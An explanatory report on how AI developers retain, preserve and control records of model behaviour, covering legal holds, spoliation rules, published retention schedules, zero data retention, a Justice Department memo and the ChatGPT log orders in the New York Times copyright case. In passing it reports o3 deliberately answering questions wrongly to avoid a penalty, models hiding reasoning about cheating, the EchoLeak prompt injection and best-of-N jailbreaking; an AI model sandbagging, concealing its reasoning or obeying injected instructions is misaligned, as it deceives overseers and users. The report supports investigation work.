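# Custody of AI safety evidence: retention, legal holds and control of records about model behaviour

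## What records AI developers hold and what decides their fate

AI safety evidence consists of records that show how an AI model behaved, in testing and in use, and what its developer knew about that behaviour. It includes people's conversations with chatbots, step-by-step logs of software agents at work, test results, saved copies of models and messages among staff. AI developers hold nearly all of it, and they ordinarily decide how long to keep each kind of record and who outside the company may read it. A court, regulator or researcher who later wants to establish what a model did has to rely on the records that those decisions leave available.

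Several disputes in 2025 and 2026 concerned AI developers' records, including copyright lawsuits over ChatGPT logs and a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders have few other sources of evidence. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, so they lack the logs and system details that would help explain why an agent went wrong (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025).

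### What each record can prove

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" broadly, for any record that the use of an AI system generates: prompts, responses, reasoning, tool calls, tool results, and metadata such as timestamps. The simplest kind is the log of a user's conversation, which can show what text a model gave a particular person. In bulk, these logs can also show how common a behaviour was among real users.

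Conversation records are much weaker evidence of what caused a model's behaviour than of the behaviour itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced its models' growing habit of putting goblins into their metaphors. Conversation traffic showed that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. To find the cause, staff had to compare outputs generated during training. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above those without in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. An outsider with every ChatGPT conversation but no training records could have located the habit but not confirmed its source.

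For agents, meaning models that run in a loop and use tools such as a browser or a terminal, the central record is the transcript, which contains the inputs, outputs and tool use of one run. It also includes the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts) if the developer has kept it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered deception. Deliberate wrong answers can also look like ignorance. In one run they cite, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

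However, a chain of thought that shows no misconduct is weaker evidence than one that does. Ezell and colleagues note that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide that reasoning.

Tool logs record the commands an agent sent and the results it received, so investigators can use them to establish what happened to someone's files or bank account, regardless of what the model wrote about it. They also record outside content that reached the model. Ezell and colleagues analyse EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Nobody could determine from the public advisories whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had distinguished them and complied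 anyway. The two faults need different repairs, and to tell which one occurred, an investigator would need the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

Evaluation results let people compare models under fixed conditions, and a dated result shows what a developer had measured before release, but results on their own can mislead badly. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs behind τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, they found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0% on a measure of how reliably an agent succeeds five times in a row.

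Unlike the other records, a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training, lets an investigator test the model with new prompts. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good conduct. The resulting checkpoint gave almost no harmful answers in standard tests. With a system prompt about coding, it gave them ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time. Logs of the standard tests would have shown a pass, so an investigator would have needed the model itself to discover this difference.

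A series of checkpoints can also show when a problem began. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used checkpoints saved every 5 steps of a 40-step training run to find the last one at which the model was still statistically indistinguishable from a well-behaved counterpart, typically between steps 8 and 24. A developer that keeps only the finished model cannot do the same. A checkpoint does not replace a lost transcript, because running the model again produces a new sample of its behaviour. A faithful reconstruction also needs the original inputs, settings and surrounding software.

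Monitoring alerts and staff messages are the best evidence of what people at an AI company knew. OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, and the company banned the account, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts from Wall Street Journal reporting in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. In February 2026 the account's owner allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has since sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities. The alert and the internal messages can show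 whether employees weighed the user's chats months before the shooting and why they held back, which the chats alone cannot.

### Four powers over a record

The powers to hold a record, read it, delete it and decide what to publish from it are separate, but people arguing about "access to AI data" tend to treat them as one.

Custody means physical and technical possession of a record, including the power to copy, alter or delete it. Access is permission to read a record that someone else holds. A researcher who searches transcripts through a developer's own interface has access without custody. The developer can still delete the transcripts, and the researcher cannot independently check that the versions shown are complete. Kirgis and colleagues recommend this sort of gated access for independent evaluators, combined with anonymisation, to address developers' worries about trade secrets and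 privacy. It may well do so, but the developer keeps custody of the records.

A company that holds a record does not always have sole control over whether it is deleted. ChatGPT users can have their conversations deleted, and OpenAI does this within 30 days of a request, according to Subject to Inquiry, a blog of the law firm McGuireWoods. A court order can forbid a company to delete records it holds. A company can also promise to keep them, as Anthropic did in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It will keep the weights (parameters) of every publicly released model, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment does not give anyone outside Anthropic a right to examine the weights, and it does not mention checkpoints from the middle of training.

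A developer can let an outside assessor read many of its records and still keep a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove material from the assessor's report before publication.

### The duty to preserve

Unless a statute or regulation requires otherwise, a company in the United States is broadly free to delete its own records until litigation is reasonably anticipated. It then has a duty to preserve them under common law, the rules judges have developed through their decisions. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), a legal research institute's guidance for practitioners, dates the duty from when a company has notice of "a credible probability" that it will become involved in litigation, and applies the same principle to investigations.

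The duty to preserve records can therefore begin before a formal complaint. Law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's guide *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* also lists as triggers subpoenas, formal investigation orders and the point at which a company becomes aware, or should have become aware, of a potential claim. A preservation demand is a letter in which a possible opponent or an authority asks a company to keep records. It is not a court order, but a company that has received such a letter will struggle to argue that it didn't foresee a lawsuit. A preservation order comes from a court and requires the company to keep specified records. In May 2025, for example, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs.

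Judges are supposed to decide without hindsight when the duty to preserve records began. The official committee note, which e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reprints with the rule, warns that early events often give only limited information about a future lawsuit. In the Tumbler Ridge case, banning one account in June 2025 would not obviously have put OpenAI on notice of litigation, but eight deaths, allegedly at the hands of the person it had banned, plainly would have. By the time of the deaths, the conversations were more than seven months old, and a strict 30-day deletion schedule would have erased them long before.

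The duty covers relevant material within a party's "possession, custody, or control", a phrase the federal rules don't define. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (2024) sets out three tests that federal courts use. Some courts ask whether the party has a legal right to obtain the record. Some also require a party without that right to tell its opponent if it knows that a third party has the evidence. Others ask only whether the party has the practical ability to get the record. Some courts in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, use the practical ability test, while some in the Ninth, which includes California, use the legal right test.

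The choice of test matters mainly for records held by cloud hosts, contractors or business customers, and hardly at all for logs on a developer's own servers. The Sedona Conference wants courts to abandon the practical-ability test because, it says, judges have used it to hold parties responsible for documents they could not obtain. But under the narrower test, a company could avoid handing over records by storing them with a contractor on terms that gave it no right to demand them back. As a partial remedy, the Conference's commentary would let the opposing party show that such an arrangement lacked good faith and a legitimate business reason.

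### How a legal hold works

Once the duty arises, the company issues a legal hold, an internal instruction that suspends deletion of the relevant records. Lawyers identify the people and systems likely to have these records and send a notice explaining what to keep and how, which recipients acknowledge. The lawyers then monitor compliance, send reminders and release the hold when the duty ends, so ordinary deletion can resume.

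K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) observes that telling employees not to delete anything may achieve nothing if the software keeps overwriting its own histories ("ESI" means electronically stored information). Someone also has to change the setting that overwrites them. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the New York Times, a plaintiff, lost logs of ChatExplorer, an internal tool that ran on OpenAI's models. Its in-house lawyers had ordered a legal hold on the logs, but the employee responsible believed they were already under a one-year retention policy, when they were in a store that kept them for 90 days. Kilpatrick Townsend reports that the Times moved the logs after discovering the error, and that the court imposed no penalty for the loss because it found the logs irrelevant to the case.

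### When records are lost

Spoliation is the loss, alteration or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in force in its present form since 1 December 2015, sets the consequences for electronic records in federal court. The rule does not create the duty to keep them. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) summarises the three findings a judge must make before acting under the rule: the party should have preserved the information for litigation, it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and further discovery (the pre-trial exchange of evidence) cannot restore or replace the lost information. If a customer still has a copy of a missing transcript, the judge may be unable to act under the rule.

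What happens next depends on the harm and on the state of mind behind the loss:

- If the loss prejudices another party, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge might exclude a related piece of evidence, or let both sides present evidence to the jury about the loss.
- If the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information, the judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must do the same, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment. This tier needs no separate finding of prejudice.

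Even gross negligence is not enough for the upper tier. According to the committee note, reprinted by e-Discovery Team, someone who destroys evidence on purpose probably feared it, whereas evidence lost through carelessness might have helped either side. A developer that carelessly lets agent logs expire may therefore have to remedy the harm, but the court will not instruct the jury to assume the logs were unfavourable to the developer. Proof of intent is likely to be in staff messages and records of who changed which deletion setting, and the developer holds those too.

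The note also allows "reasonable steps" to fall well short of perfection. The cost of preservation and the routine, good-faith operation of a system are both relevant to whether steps are reasonable, although the prospect of litigation may require a company to interrupt that routine operation.

### The retention clock

Suppose a developer deletes agent transcripts 30 days after making them. An agent begins to misbehave on day 0, and a hold takes effect on day 50. The transcript from day 0 is deleted on day 30, and by day 50 every transcript made before day 20 is gone. A transcript made on day 20 is due for deletion on the day the hold takes effect, so it survives only if the hold comes before the deletion.

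In general, a record made at time *t* under a retention period *R* survives a hold that takes effect at time *H* only if

*t* + *R* > *H*.

In the example, the developer could have saved the whole history only by stopping deletion before day 30 or by starting with a retention period longer than 50 days. *H* is when deletion actually stops, which can be well after the lawyers send the notice, as the Times found.

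Whether the loss is also spoliation depends on when litigation first became foreseeable. If that was day 50, the developer breached no duty to preserve, and Rule 37(e) does not apply to the missing 20 days. But if an engineer's report made a claim foreseeable on day 35, the developer would have had a duty from that day to keep the transcripts that still existed, which were those made after day 5. The ones made after day 5 and before day 20 expired while that duty applied.

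Companies also keep different records for different lengths of time. A legal hold may preserve an engineer's message complaining about an agent but not the transcript that prompted the complaint. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a schedule like that, evidence of misconduct that the developer fails to detect expires sooner than evidence of misconduct it detects.

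### Reasons to keep and reasons to delete

Keeping records makes it possible to investigate faults, including ones nobody thought to look for when the model ran. It also creates legal, privacy and security risks. An opponent in a lawsuit can demand the records, and privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, will not cover ordinary testing records merely because a lawyer suggested making them. Conversations contain personal information. Agent logs can contain passwords and access keys that users handed over, so a large archive of them is worth stealing. The law firm K&L Gates advises companies to keep what counts as a business record and to consider disposing of exploratory prompts and drafts that informed no decision. That advice is sensible for an ordinary company but awkward for a developer whose discarded test runs may be the only trace of a fault.

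Ezell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which providers keep complete logs for a default initial period, extend it if an investigation needs longer, and store logs for longer from the outset where agents handle money, use people's accounts or view weapon-related material. They acknowledge a gap for some approved customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs the provider does not store after processing, subject to exceptions. The retention period *R* is then zero, and a hold cannot recover anything from before it took effect. They propose strict eligibility rules for these customers, hoping to have fewer incidents to investigate.

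## Retention schedules, zero data retention and the Justice Department's 2026 guidance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish how long they keep prompts and their models' responses. The periods range from about a day to several years, and some records stay until a user deletes them. The period depends mostly on the product and the customer's settings, but it can be much longer if a safety system flags the conversation.

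### Published retention periods

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* give the terms for consumer chats. Separate terms cover business customers, who use the models through workplace subscriptions or through an API, an interface that lets a company's own software send prompts to a model. Their retention periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, OpenAI's developer guide to data controls and Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Google describes its monitoring for abuse in another cloud document. Few of these documents carry a full date, so the table gives a month in which each set of terms applied.

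| Service | Ordinary records | After the user deletes them | Flagged or reviewed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer plans (July 2026) | As long as "reasonably necessary"; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Deleted within 30 days | Text up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, API and business (June 2026) | API: 30 days. Saved business chats: until the customer deletes them | Deleted within 30 days | Text up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
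| OpenAI, ChatGPT (November 2026) | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Deleted within 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | No separate period; the security exception can apply |
| OpenAI, API (November 2026) | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days; other stored data varies by feature | Varies by feature; 30 days for the Assistants feature | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm; no stated maximum |
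| Google, Gemini Apps (May 2026) | 18 months by default; 72 hours for temporary chats or with Keep Activity off | Human-reviewed chats remain for up to 3 years | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Google, cloud customers (October 2026; flagged prompts, September 2025) | Caches up to 24 hours; 3 to 30 days for some features | Customers can delete some agent sessions early | Flagged prompts up to 30 days |

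Many retention schedules use a 30-day period, but it starts at different times. For a saved chat in Claude or ChatGPT, it starts when the user deletes the chat, so a chat that nobody deletes can last for years. For text sent through Anthropic's API, it starts when the text arrives. Companies often build their agents on an API, so the provider's copy of an agent's work on a contract may be gone in a month, while a student's saved homework chat remains.

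Anthropic can keep safety scores up to five years longer than the text they describe. In year three, the company might still be able to show that its classifier flagged a conversation but not produce the conversation itself, so nobody could check whether the classifier was right.

Google keeps human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, but disconnects them from the user's account. These chats could help someone study how Gemini behaves in general, but they would probably be of little use for proving what Gemini told a particular person.

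A request to OpenAI's API can leave two records. The abuse-monitoring log can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The second record, which OpenAI calls application state, is the data that a feature stores to continue a task. The Agents and Conversations features keep this data until the customer deletes it, the Responses feature keeps it for at least 30 days by default, and the Chat Completions feature ordinarily keeps none. Two companies could therefore build similar agents on different features and end up with very different records of what those agents did.

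Files and the conversations about them can be kept for different lengths of time. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete a file that the user saved separately, and in some Enterprise workspaces unsaved files can expire after 48 hours. An investigator may therefore have the conversation about a spreadsheet without the spreadsheet, or the reverse. In workplace products, the customer's administrators may also set the retention schedule. According to OpenAI's listing in Slack's app directory, they can do so with a minimum of 90 days.

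### Why the periods differ

Short retention periods are mainly meant to protect privacy, but some data remains even under the most private settings. Google keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours when a user has turned Keep Activity off, partly so that Gemini can use the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its replies and partly as a precaution against system failure.

Companies have a reason to keep data longer if they train on it. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for five years only if the user has allowed it to train on them, and it stores them in de-identified form. Anthropic also keeps feedback and the data attached to it for five years, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. Feedback may be some of the most useful consumer data for an investigator, since a user who presses thumbs-down has often noticed something wrong.

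Companies also keep text to catch abuse that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. A provider that discards each prompt after answering it cannot compare these variations, or connect the harmless-looking requests that make up an espionage campaign.

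Anthropic keeps API traffic for 30 days as standard, but business customers can negotiate a different period, including zero. These customers may hold health records or confidential business plans, and may have made promises about who will store them.

Storage costs presumably encourage companies to delete long agent transcripts, but none of the three companies mentions these costs in its terms. Google keeps cached data for up to 24 hours to make its models respond faster, so saving computation can lengthen retention slightly. Legal exposure can also shorten or lengthen retention. A company that deletes a chat on schedule has less to hand over in a later lawsuit, but OpenAI reserves the right to keep deleted chats when the law requires it, as it had to under a court order in 2025.

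### Records outside the published schedules

All these periods apply to text from users and customers and the answers they receive. In these terms, none of the three companies gives a retention period for transcripts of agents its own staff use, logs of training runs, results of its own safety tests or checkpoints from the middle of training. OpenAI's API schedule does list customers' own evaluations and fine-tuning jobs (extra training on a customer's data), which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes them.

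The developers keep some internal records for a while. OpenAI could trace the goblin metaphors to a reward signal only because its staff could still compare outputs from training. But an outsider cannot tell from that episode whether OpenAI normally keeps such outputs for a month or ten years.

A lawyer whose client was harmed by an agent on Anthropic's API can work out from the published retention schedule that a preservation demand should arrive within 30 days. Internal evidence is harder to save because a lawyer who suspects that the developer saw the same fault in its own tests has no published date to work from.

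### How zero data retention works

Zero data retention changes what the provider stores after the model has answered. On OpenAI's API the process is roughly as follows:

1. The customer applies, and OpenAI decides whether to approve it. The customer then switches on zero retention for its whole organisation or for one project.
2. The customer's software sends a prompt. The model answers it, and automated safety systems evaluate that interaction on its own.
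3. OpenAI returns the answer and leaves the prompt and answer out of its abuse-monitoring logs. If the customer's software asks OpenAI to store the response, OpenAI ignores the request.
4. OpenAI is left with account, billing and usage data, and any safety signal its systems produced. The customer has whatever its own software saved.

Zero retention has several exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material. Its Agents, Conversations, file-storage and batch-processing features do not qualify for zero retention and may store content even when the customer has switched it on. OpenAI can also hold encrypted cache data on its machines for up to 24 hours. When a model sends data to another company's tool, that company applies its own retention policy and may keep a copy that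 neither the customer nor OpenAI controls.

OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for a customer after telling the customer in writing. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. OpenAI calls this Safety Retention and reserves it for investigating or preventing severe risks. An investigator should therefore ask which model and features a customer used before accepting that the provider kept no content.

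Google Cloud customers who want zero retention must change several settings. They have to address the logging Google uses to monitor abuse, turn off caching and set one of Google's interfaces not to store conversations, which it does by default. They also have to avoid some features, such as grounding answers in Google Search or Google Maps, because Google stores the queries for up to three days for Search and 30 for Maps, and customers cannot turn this off. For some advanced models, zero retention may be impossible.

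Google can log requests and responses to a database table that the customer designates. This logging is off by default, and Google tells customers who want zero data retention to leave it off. If a company follows this advice and builds no log of its own, neither it nor Google will have a copy of the requests and responses if they are later needed as evidence.

### Zero retention for the most capable models

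Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. It keeps prompts and outputs from every "Mythos-class" model for 30 days and plans to do the same for later models of similar capability. The class includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The rule applies even to customers who have zero retention for other models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

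If a customer uses one of these models through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud, and Google's cloud has a similar arrangement. Someone seeking a transcript might therefore have to send a preservation demand to the cloud company as well as to Anthropic.

OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in storage the customer controls. When the system finds a possible risk, OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share the underlying text. By November, OpenAI's developer guide listed the system as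 an option and required customers who use it to set up their own storage.

"Zero retention" is a slightly misleading name for this arrangement, because the customer has custody of a record. OpenAI also said it was developing a version in which it would store the text encrypted with keys that only the customer controls, so OpenAI could not read it.

OpenAI's design protects confidential text better, and an honest customer can still investigate its own alerts. But a customer that misuses the model holds the evidence of its own misuse. Anthropic's 30-day copy would be much more useful in that case, if someone asks for it in time.

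### Reconstructing events from the customer's logs

A customer with zero data retention can still reconstruct much of what happened if it planned ahead. Its software assembles each prompt and receives each answer, so it can save both. If the agent acts on the customer's own systems, the customer can also record each tool call, the result, the account the agent used and any human approval. Email servers and accounting software often keep separate records of what changed, which can confirm or contradict the agent's log.

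The customer can save only what the provider returns, which may exclude parts of the model's chain of thought and the outputs of the provider's own safety classifiers. The customer also needs to record exactly which model it used. OpenAI offers many models under dated names, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, so a log that records only "GPT-5.2" may not be enough to identify the version later.

### Preserved weights and rerunning a model

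In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models. This matters for investigations because an investigator can try the same inputs again if the original model still exists. Anthropic listed the loss of research on past models among the drawbacks of retiring them. It also promised to interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and to preserve reports of the interviews. These interviews are poor evidence about a particular incident, because a model does not ordinarily remember its conversations with users.

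Rerunning a model can help establish what caused its behaviour. Suppose an agent transferred money after reading a suspicious email. An investigator could run the agent many times with and without the email, then compare how often it made the transfer. The original transcript alone cannot provide that comparison.

Rare behaviour takes many attempts to find, however. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is

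1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In *Conditional misalignment*, the retrained GPT-4o gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time. At that rate, 100 runs would have about a 34% chance of producing even one harmful answer, and an investigator would need roughly 730 runs for a 95% chance. A company that reran its model 100 times and found no harmful answers would not have shown that the model was incapable of giving them.

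The weights are also only part of the product. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable 5, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Someone testing the shared weights without those safeguards could get an answer that no Fable 5 user would have received.

### The Justice Department memorandum

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "SI", or "Super Intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, writes that the term's legal definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. The guidance therefore concerns a manufacturer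 that uses an AI purchasing agent as well as the company that trained the model.

The fifth of the six principles in Attorney General Todd Blanche's memorandum concerns records. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's files "permit a reliable account" of how the AI system behaved and how the company's people used it, including what they told it to do and any concerns they raised. A complete agent transcript would not be enough if the company had lost an engineer's message warning that the agent was exceeding its authority.

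Blanche's suggested questions include whether independent personnel can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and third parties, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. He gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine, asking whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use and whether the company kept other evidence.

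The guidance "creates no new legal obligations" (memorandum quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It requires no particular technology, testing method or recordkeeping procedure and, unlike some statutes, sets no minimum retention period. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and under most statutes poor controls do not establish that anyone had a guilty state of mind.

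Even so, a company's records could affect how prosecutors treat it. The memorandum supplements the department's existing principles for prosecuting businesses. Under those principles, prosecutors consider whether a compliance programme is well designed, properly resourced and effective in practice. They may give a company credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to stop misconduct. Early detection followed by self-reporting can also count strongly in the company's favour, but a company that cannot see what its agents did will struggle to detect misconduct early.

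Blanche's memorandum goes further than the duty to preserve evidence in civil litigation. A company that adopted zero retention years before anyone could foresee a dispute has not breached that duty, but prosecutors following the memorandum can still ask whether the decision was sensible when the company made it. If the company cannot justify the decision, it will probably receive less credit for its compliance programme rather than a penalty for spoliation.

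It is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat a company that chose zero retention to comply with privacy law. Robinson says this is worth watching, and the department's task force may revise the guidance. The most defensible arrangement is probably for the company to keep a restricted copy of the records in-house and let the provider keep none, at least where the agent can spend money or sign agreements. The guidance does not give outside researchers or victims any right to see records held by the company or the provider.

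### An overnight contract change

Robinson gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order while no employee is at work. Suppose this happens at a manufacturer on the night of 1 March, and the new price is 20% higher. Prosecutors later suspect that a purchasing manager arranged the increase in return for a kickback.

The manufacturer's ordinary business systems will probably have the old and new contracts, the email and the order. These records show what changed, but not whether the manager told the agent to raise the price, the agent misread a pricing policy, or the supplier hid an instruction in an earlier email. Only the first explanation would fit the prosecutors' theory, and they need the text the agent received to distinguish it from the other two.

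Under a 30-day schedule, the provider's copy of that text expires on 31 March. If an auditor notices the price on 20 March, the manufacturer has 11 days to export what it can and ask the provider to preserve the rest. A legal hold inside the manufacturer does not automatically stop deletion at the provider. If nobody notices before a subpoena arrives on 30 April, the provider's copy will have expired a month earlier.

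By 30 April, a manufacturer could also have lost its records of who or what logged in. Microsoft is previewing a system that gives agents their own identities, so that a company can tell an agent's request for access from one made by the employee who runs it. The system's sign-in and audit logs expire after seven to 30 days unless the customer sends them elsewhere, according to Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*.

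With zero retention, the provider has no ordinary copy to preserve, even on 2 March. If the manufacturer has kept its own prompts, incoming emails, tool calls and approvals for a year, it can still give prosecutors a good account on 30 April, and its choice of zero retention looks reasonable. If it kept only the contract, the email and the order, it would have to explain why it let an agent commit the company's money overnight without recording the agent's instructions, which would be hard to defend.

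A manufacturer that relied only on the provider's 30-day copy would be in almost the same position by 30 April. That period matters a great deal if someone notices a problem within weeks, but a kickback could easily take longer to surface. Prosecutors who ask only whether a company chose zero retention could miss one that never copied its records during the 30 days the provider kept them.

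## ChatGPT conversation logs in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. Other news organisations and authors brought similar suits, and in 2025 a judicial panel combined many of them in a federal court in New York. The news organisations also allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, which is known as regurgitation. OpenAI holds the logs that would show how often this happens, and it was deleting some of them when the Times sued.

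### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2024, the Times sent OpenAI a demand to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. According to the Ars Technica report *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, the news organisations allege that it took them 11 months to learn that OpenAI was still deleting relevant logs. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued.

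In January 2025 they took the matter to Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles pretrial disputes in the case. Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She also described a hypothetical user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

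OpenAI argued that the deleted conversations would add little because it was keeping tens of billions of others. That is true only if the deleted chats resemble the kept ones. Suppose users delete a tenth of all their chats but half of those in which they got round a paywall. A sample of the surviving chats, however large, would then understate how often people get round paywalls by about 44%.

On 13 May 2025 Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Wang's *Order* (2025) applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. She issued it partly because OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would keep this data without a court order.

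OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider on 15 May, and she declined the next day. Her second *Order* (2025) left open whether deleted chats differed from the others and whether keeping them all was proportionate to the needs of the case. She invited both sides to propose limits or a way to test for a difference. It made sense to preserve the chats first, since OpenAI could delete them later if they proved irrelevant but could not recover them once deleted.

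OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds, telling the court that keeping chats against users' wishes to give one side an advantage in litigation was an "unprecedented" violation, as Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reported. In OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), chief operating officer Brad Lightcap explained to users that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, and OpenAI had no stored data to preserve for customers with zero data retention.

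The order did not give the newspapers access to anyone's chats. OpenAI kept custody and said it had put the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. But a conversation about an illness that a user had deleted now stayed in storage, where a hacker or a later litigant might get at it. Some companies thought OpenAI might be breaching its contracts with them by keeping confidential data for longer, according to The Decoder.

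OpenAI's appeal to privacy also drew attention to how much data it chose to store. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. That is a bit unfair, because users expect to find their old chats, but it is a reasonable criticism of keeping data longer than the service needs.

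### How the order ended

The two sides negotiated a way out, and the court approved it on 9 October 2025. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, summarise the terms:

- OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted logs ended as of 26 September 2025.
- OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside.
- The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where privacy law limits how long companies may store personal data.
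- OpenAI had to go on preserving logs for selected accounts, which an appendix identified by their internet domains.

OpenAI went back to its ordinary deletion schedule for most people but kept some user data dating from April to September 2025. The data probably starts in April because of the 30-day deletion period. A chat deleted in mid-April would still have been on OpenAI's systems when Wang issued her order on 13 May.

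The order came too late to save chats that OpenAI had permanently deleted in the previous 16 months of the lawsuit. Wang could have saved almost four months of those chats by granting the newspapers' request in January. She had reason to hesitate because so many people's chats were involved, but the delay made any later sample less complete.

### A sample of 20 million conversations

The parties also disputed how many of the preserved logs the plaintiffs could read. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The news organisations later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million, citing the technical work needed to prepare more. The plaintiffs accepted 20 million as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

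Sample size matters when the behaviour is rare. If ChatGPT reproduced a news article in one conversation in a million, 20 million conversations would contain about 20 examples and 120 million would contain about 120. Twenty examples would show that regurgitation happens but give only a rough idea of its rate.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes how the company prepared the sample. OpenAI selected consumer conversations at random from those two years, leaving out business and API customers. It then ran the chats through a procedure meant to remove names, passwords and other sensitive details. The Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would be able to read the result but not make it public outside the court process.

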